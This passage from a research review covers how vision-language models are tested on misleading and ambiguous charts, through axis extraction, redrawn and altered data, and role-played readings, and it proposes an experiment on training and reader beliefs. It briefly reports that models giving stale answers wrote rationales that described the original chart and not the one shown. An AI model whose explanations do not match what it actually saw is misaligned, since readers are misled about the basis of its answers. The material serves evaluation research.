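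Tonglet and colleagues tested three models on a sample of 30 misleading charts. Each model extracted the axes correctly for 20 to 25 of the charts, but for at least half of the 30, it had the right axes and still gave a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they gave Qwen3-VL-8B enlarged crops of the chart. Its trap rate stayed at 27.2%, meaning it was fooled just as often, though its other errors fell from 20.7% to 15.4%.

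A fuller description may help stronger models. Mahbub and colleagues had a model first write out the chart's data, marks, axis properties and scale ranges in a fixed format. A second step used both this description and the original image to answer the question. The prompt did not say that the chart might be misleading, though the format had an optional field for warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deception Score, which measures the error a misleading design adds, fell from 0.099 to 0.024. Because the description included the data as well as the axes, it is unclear how much the axis details contributed.

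A program can also apply fixed rules to the axis description. For the Misviz benchmark, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues wrote rules for six design flaws, including truncated, inverted and dual axes. On synthetic charts with known axes, 99.7% of the flagged charts were misleading, but the rules found only 52.2% of the misleading charts. On real charts, a model had to extract the axes first, and the rules then found only 20.4% of the misleading charts. Only 63.1% of the flagged charts were misleading, a lower share than in the whole collection (about 70%). So far, such rules are useful only to someone who has the code behind a chart, not just a screenshot.

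A program could also use the axis description to detect claims based on bar heights alone, though this is only a proposal. It can calculate from the axis start the rise that the heights suggest, which is 156% here. A claim close to 156% and far from 5.1% probably came from comparing heights.

### Redrawing the same data and changing the data

Two other checks require several versions of a chart. When only the design changes, the answer should stay the same, and when only the data change, it should change to match.

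The table shows both checks applied to the question "By what percentage did sales change?" One model compares the bar heights, and another repeats a memorized answer. In half the versions, sales for 2016 fall to 15,200.

| 2016 sales | Axis starts at | Correct answer | Model that compares heights | Model that remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,303 | 0 | +5.1% | +5.1% | +5.1% |
| 16,303 | 15,000 | +5.1% | +156% | +5.1% |
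| 15,200 | 0 | −2.0% | −2.0% | +5.1% |
| 15,200 | 15,000 | −2.0% | −61% | +5.1% |

Changing the axis exposes the model that compares heights, and changing the data exposes the one that answers from memory. A model that halves every value would still give correct percentages in all four versions, so the tester also has to ask for at least one of the values.

Mahbub and colleagues drew 800 pairs, the largest test of the first kind covered here. The Deception Score is an average, so if the deceptive design adds two steps of error on one pair and removes two on another, the changes cancel out. Anyone who reuses the test could reveal this by also reporting how many answers changed. The data also come from ChartQA, which many models have trained on, so a model may remember some of the values.

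In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of test. They took 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum, had a model rewrite each chart as code, and generated ten versions with new data. A program recalculated the answers. They then looked at the questions that each of 15 models had answered correctly on the original chart. The table shows the results on the new versions, in percent. A stale answer repeats the original answer when it is no longer correct.

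| Collection | Models | Correct | Stale | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Closed | 92.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| CharXiv | Closed | 72.6 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3 | 14.9 | 37.8 |
| ChartMuseum | Closed | 57.9 | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0 | 15.8 | 43.2 |

Most failures were new wrong answers, so the models usually responded to the change in the chart. Stale answers, which repeat the answer given for the original chart, are more worrying for a reader because the rationale may describe the old chart. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the longest-lasting activity in a group. It chose watching television for the new chart, as it had for the original, and supported the choice with details that fitted the original better. In three models, rationales for stale answers reused far more claims from the original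 rationale than rationales for other wrong answers did.

These figures probably overstate how often models depend on shortcuts. A model gets some original questions right by luck and will not be equally lucky on the new versions. Comparing accuracy on all the questions avoids this problem. On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 answered 70.4% of the original questions correctly, 71.8% when the charts were redrawn with the same data, and 55.4% when the data changed. The 15-point fall is real, but some of the new charts may also have been harder. In one, the answer was a month that the axis no longer labelled. On CharXiv, changing the data did not lower the closed models' average accuracy.

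The version redrawn with the same data is an important control, because any new image can change a model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* shows this with photographs. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 3.6% of cases when an image editor was instructed to change nothing, and in 9.4% when the editor removed an object.

Developers can also train on such charts. *Learning More from Less (2026)* makes small edits to the code behind a chart and trains a model to tell the resulting versions apart. A tester needs new charts and new kinds of edits to find out whether a model trained this way has learned to read the data.

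### Charts with several defensible readings

All of these checks assume that only one answer is right. But "sales rose by almost 800 homes" and "sales barely rose, by 5%" are both accurate descriptions of the home-sales chart, and they leave different impressions. A verifier with only one of them in its answer key would reject the other.

Chan, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations*, studied how often such readings diverge. They asked models to interpret 24 public charts while playing different people, such as a journalist or a police officer. A panel of three models then compared 11,083 pairs of statements about the patterns on the charts:

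- Compatible statements (26.6%) give the same reading, or one implies the other.
- Disjoint statements (69.1%) describe different things without conflict, such as a low point and a long-term trend.
- Opposing statements (3.7%) contradict each other or create conflicting impressions.

The panel could not agree on the rest.

In 178 of the 412 opposing pairs, the statements directly contradicted each other, so at least one was probably a misreading rather than a sign that the chart was ambiguous. In the other 234, about 2% of all pairs, the statements conflicted in framing and both could be true. The panel did not check the statements against the charts. It agreed with human labels on 101 of 115 pairs, although the team had used 40 of those pairs to develop the instructions.

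The team also compared two versions of a chart of US unemployment after the 2007–2009 recession. The original gave the government's 8% benchmark only in the caption, while the redesign showed it as a line. When the question was whether the government had kept its promise, 8 of 16 statements about the original mentioned the benchmark, compared with 13 of 14 about the redesign. Compatible pairs rose from 25% to 44%, but opposing pairs stayed at about 4%. Some of the simulated readers correctly stressed that unemployment eventually fell below 8%, and others, also correctly, that it stayed above 8% for a long time.

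Chan and colleagues treat the simulated readers as a way to find possible ambiguities, not as a substitute for real people. Their results suggest a proposal for scoring claims about ambiguous charts. Each claim would have to state what it measures, over what period and against what benchmark. The verifier would check those facts and accept any framing consistent with them. "Unemployment fell below 8%, but only after the deadline" would pass, but "The policy failed" couldn't be scored because the chart doesn't show what counts as failure.

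### Measuring what readers believe

The last check is to show people the model's reading and ask what they now believe, because a claim with correct numbers can still mislead.

Researchers should ask readers for a number as well as an impression. A researcher could ask, "By what percentage did sales rise?" and then have readers rate the rise from "a little" to "a lot". Only the percentage has a correct value, so the researcher would compare the ratings with those of people who saw the honest chart. Readers should answer before anyone suggests that the reading might be wrong, because a warning could make them more careful than usual.

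### An experiment on training and readers

The proposed experiment would test how training a model on chart answers affects the beliefs of people who rely on it. It would start with four copies of the same model, train three of them, and give those three the same ordinary chart questions.

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None |
| Answer only | Reward for the correct final answer |
| Unchecked reading | The same reward, but the model must also write a data table and describe the axes |
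| Checked reading | The same, with extra reward when the table and axes match the true data |

The third copy is needed because writing a table can itself change accuracy. Comparing the third copy with the fourth would show what checking the table adds. A program should draw all the training charts so the researchers know the true data and axes.

The test charts would come in the four versions used in the home-sales table, with two sets of data and two axes. Their data should not come from ChartQA or any other collection used in training. For each copy, researchers would record:

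1. how much the deceptive axis increases trap answers
2. how often the answer changes correctly when the data change
3. whether the stated values and axes match the chart
4. how confident the model is in its wrong answers

Each form of training would need several runs with different random seeds. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

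$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 1.9$$

so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. A larger set of test questions would not solve this, because the variation comes from the training.

In the second part, people would see a chart alone, the chart with a model's answer, or the chart with the model's answer and rationale. They would not know which copy wrote the text. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a false belief. For the home-sales chart, that could be any estimate below 2.5% or above 10%, roughly half or twice the true rise.

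The main outcome would be the share of readers with a false belief, measured on a random sample of all the model's answers, right and wrong. To detect a fall from 16% to 12% with 80% power, the study would need about 1,200 independent judgements per group, and more if each person judged several charts.

A separate comparison would use only the questions that every copy answered wrongly. It would show whether training had made the errors more convincing.
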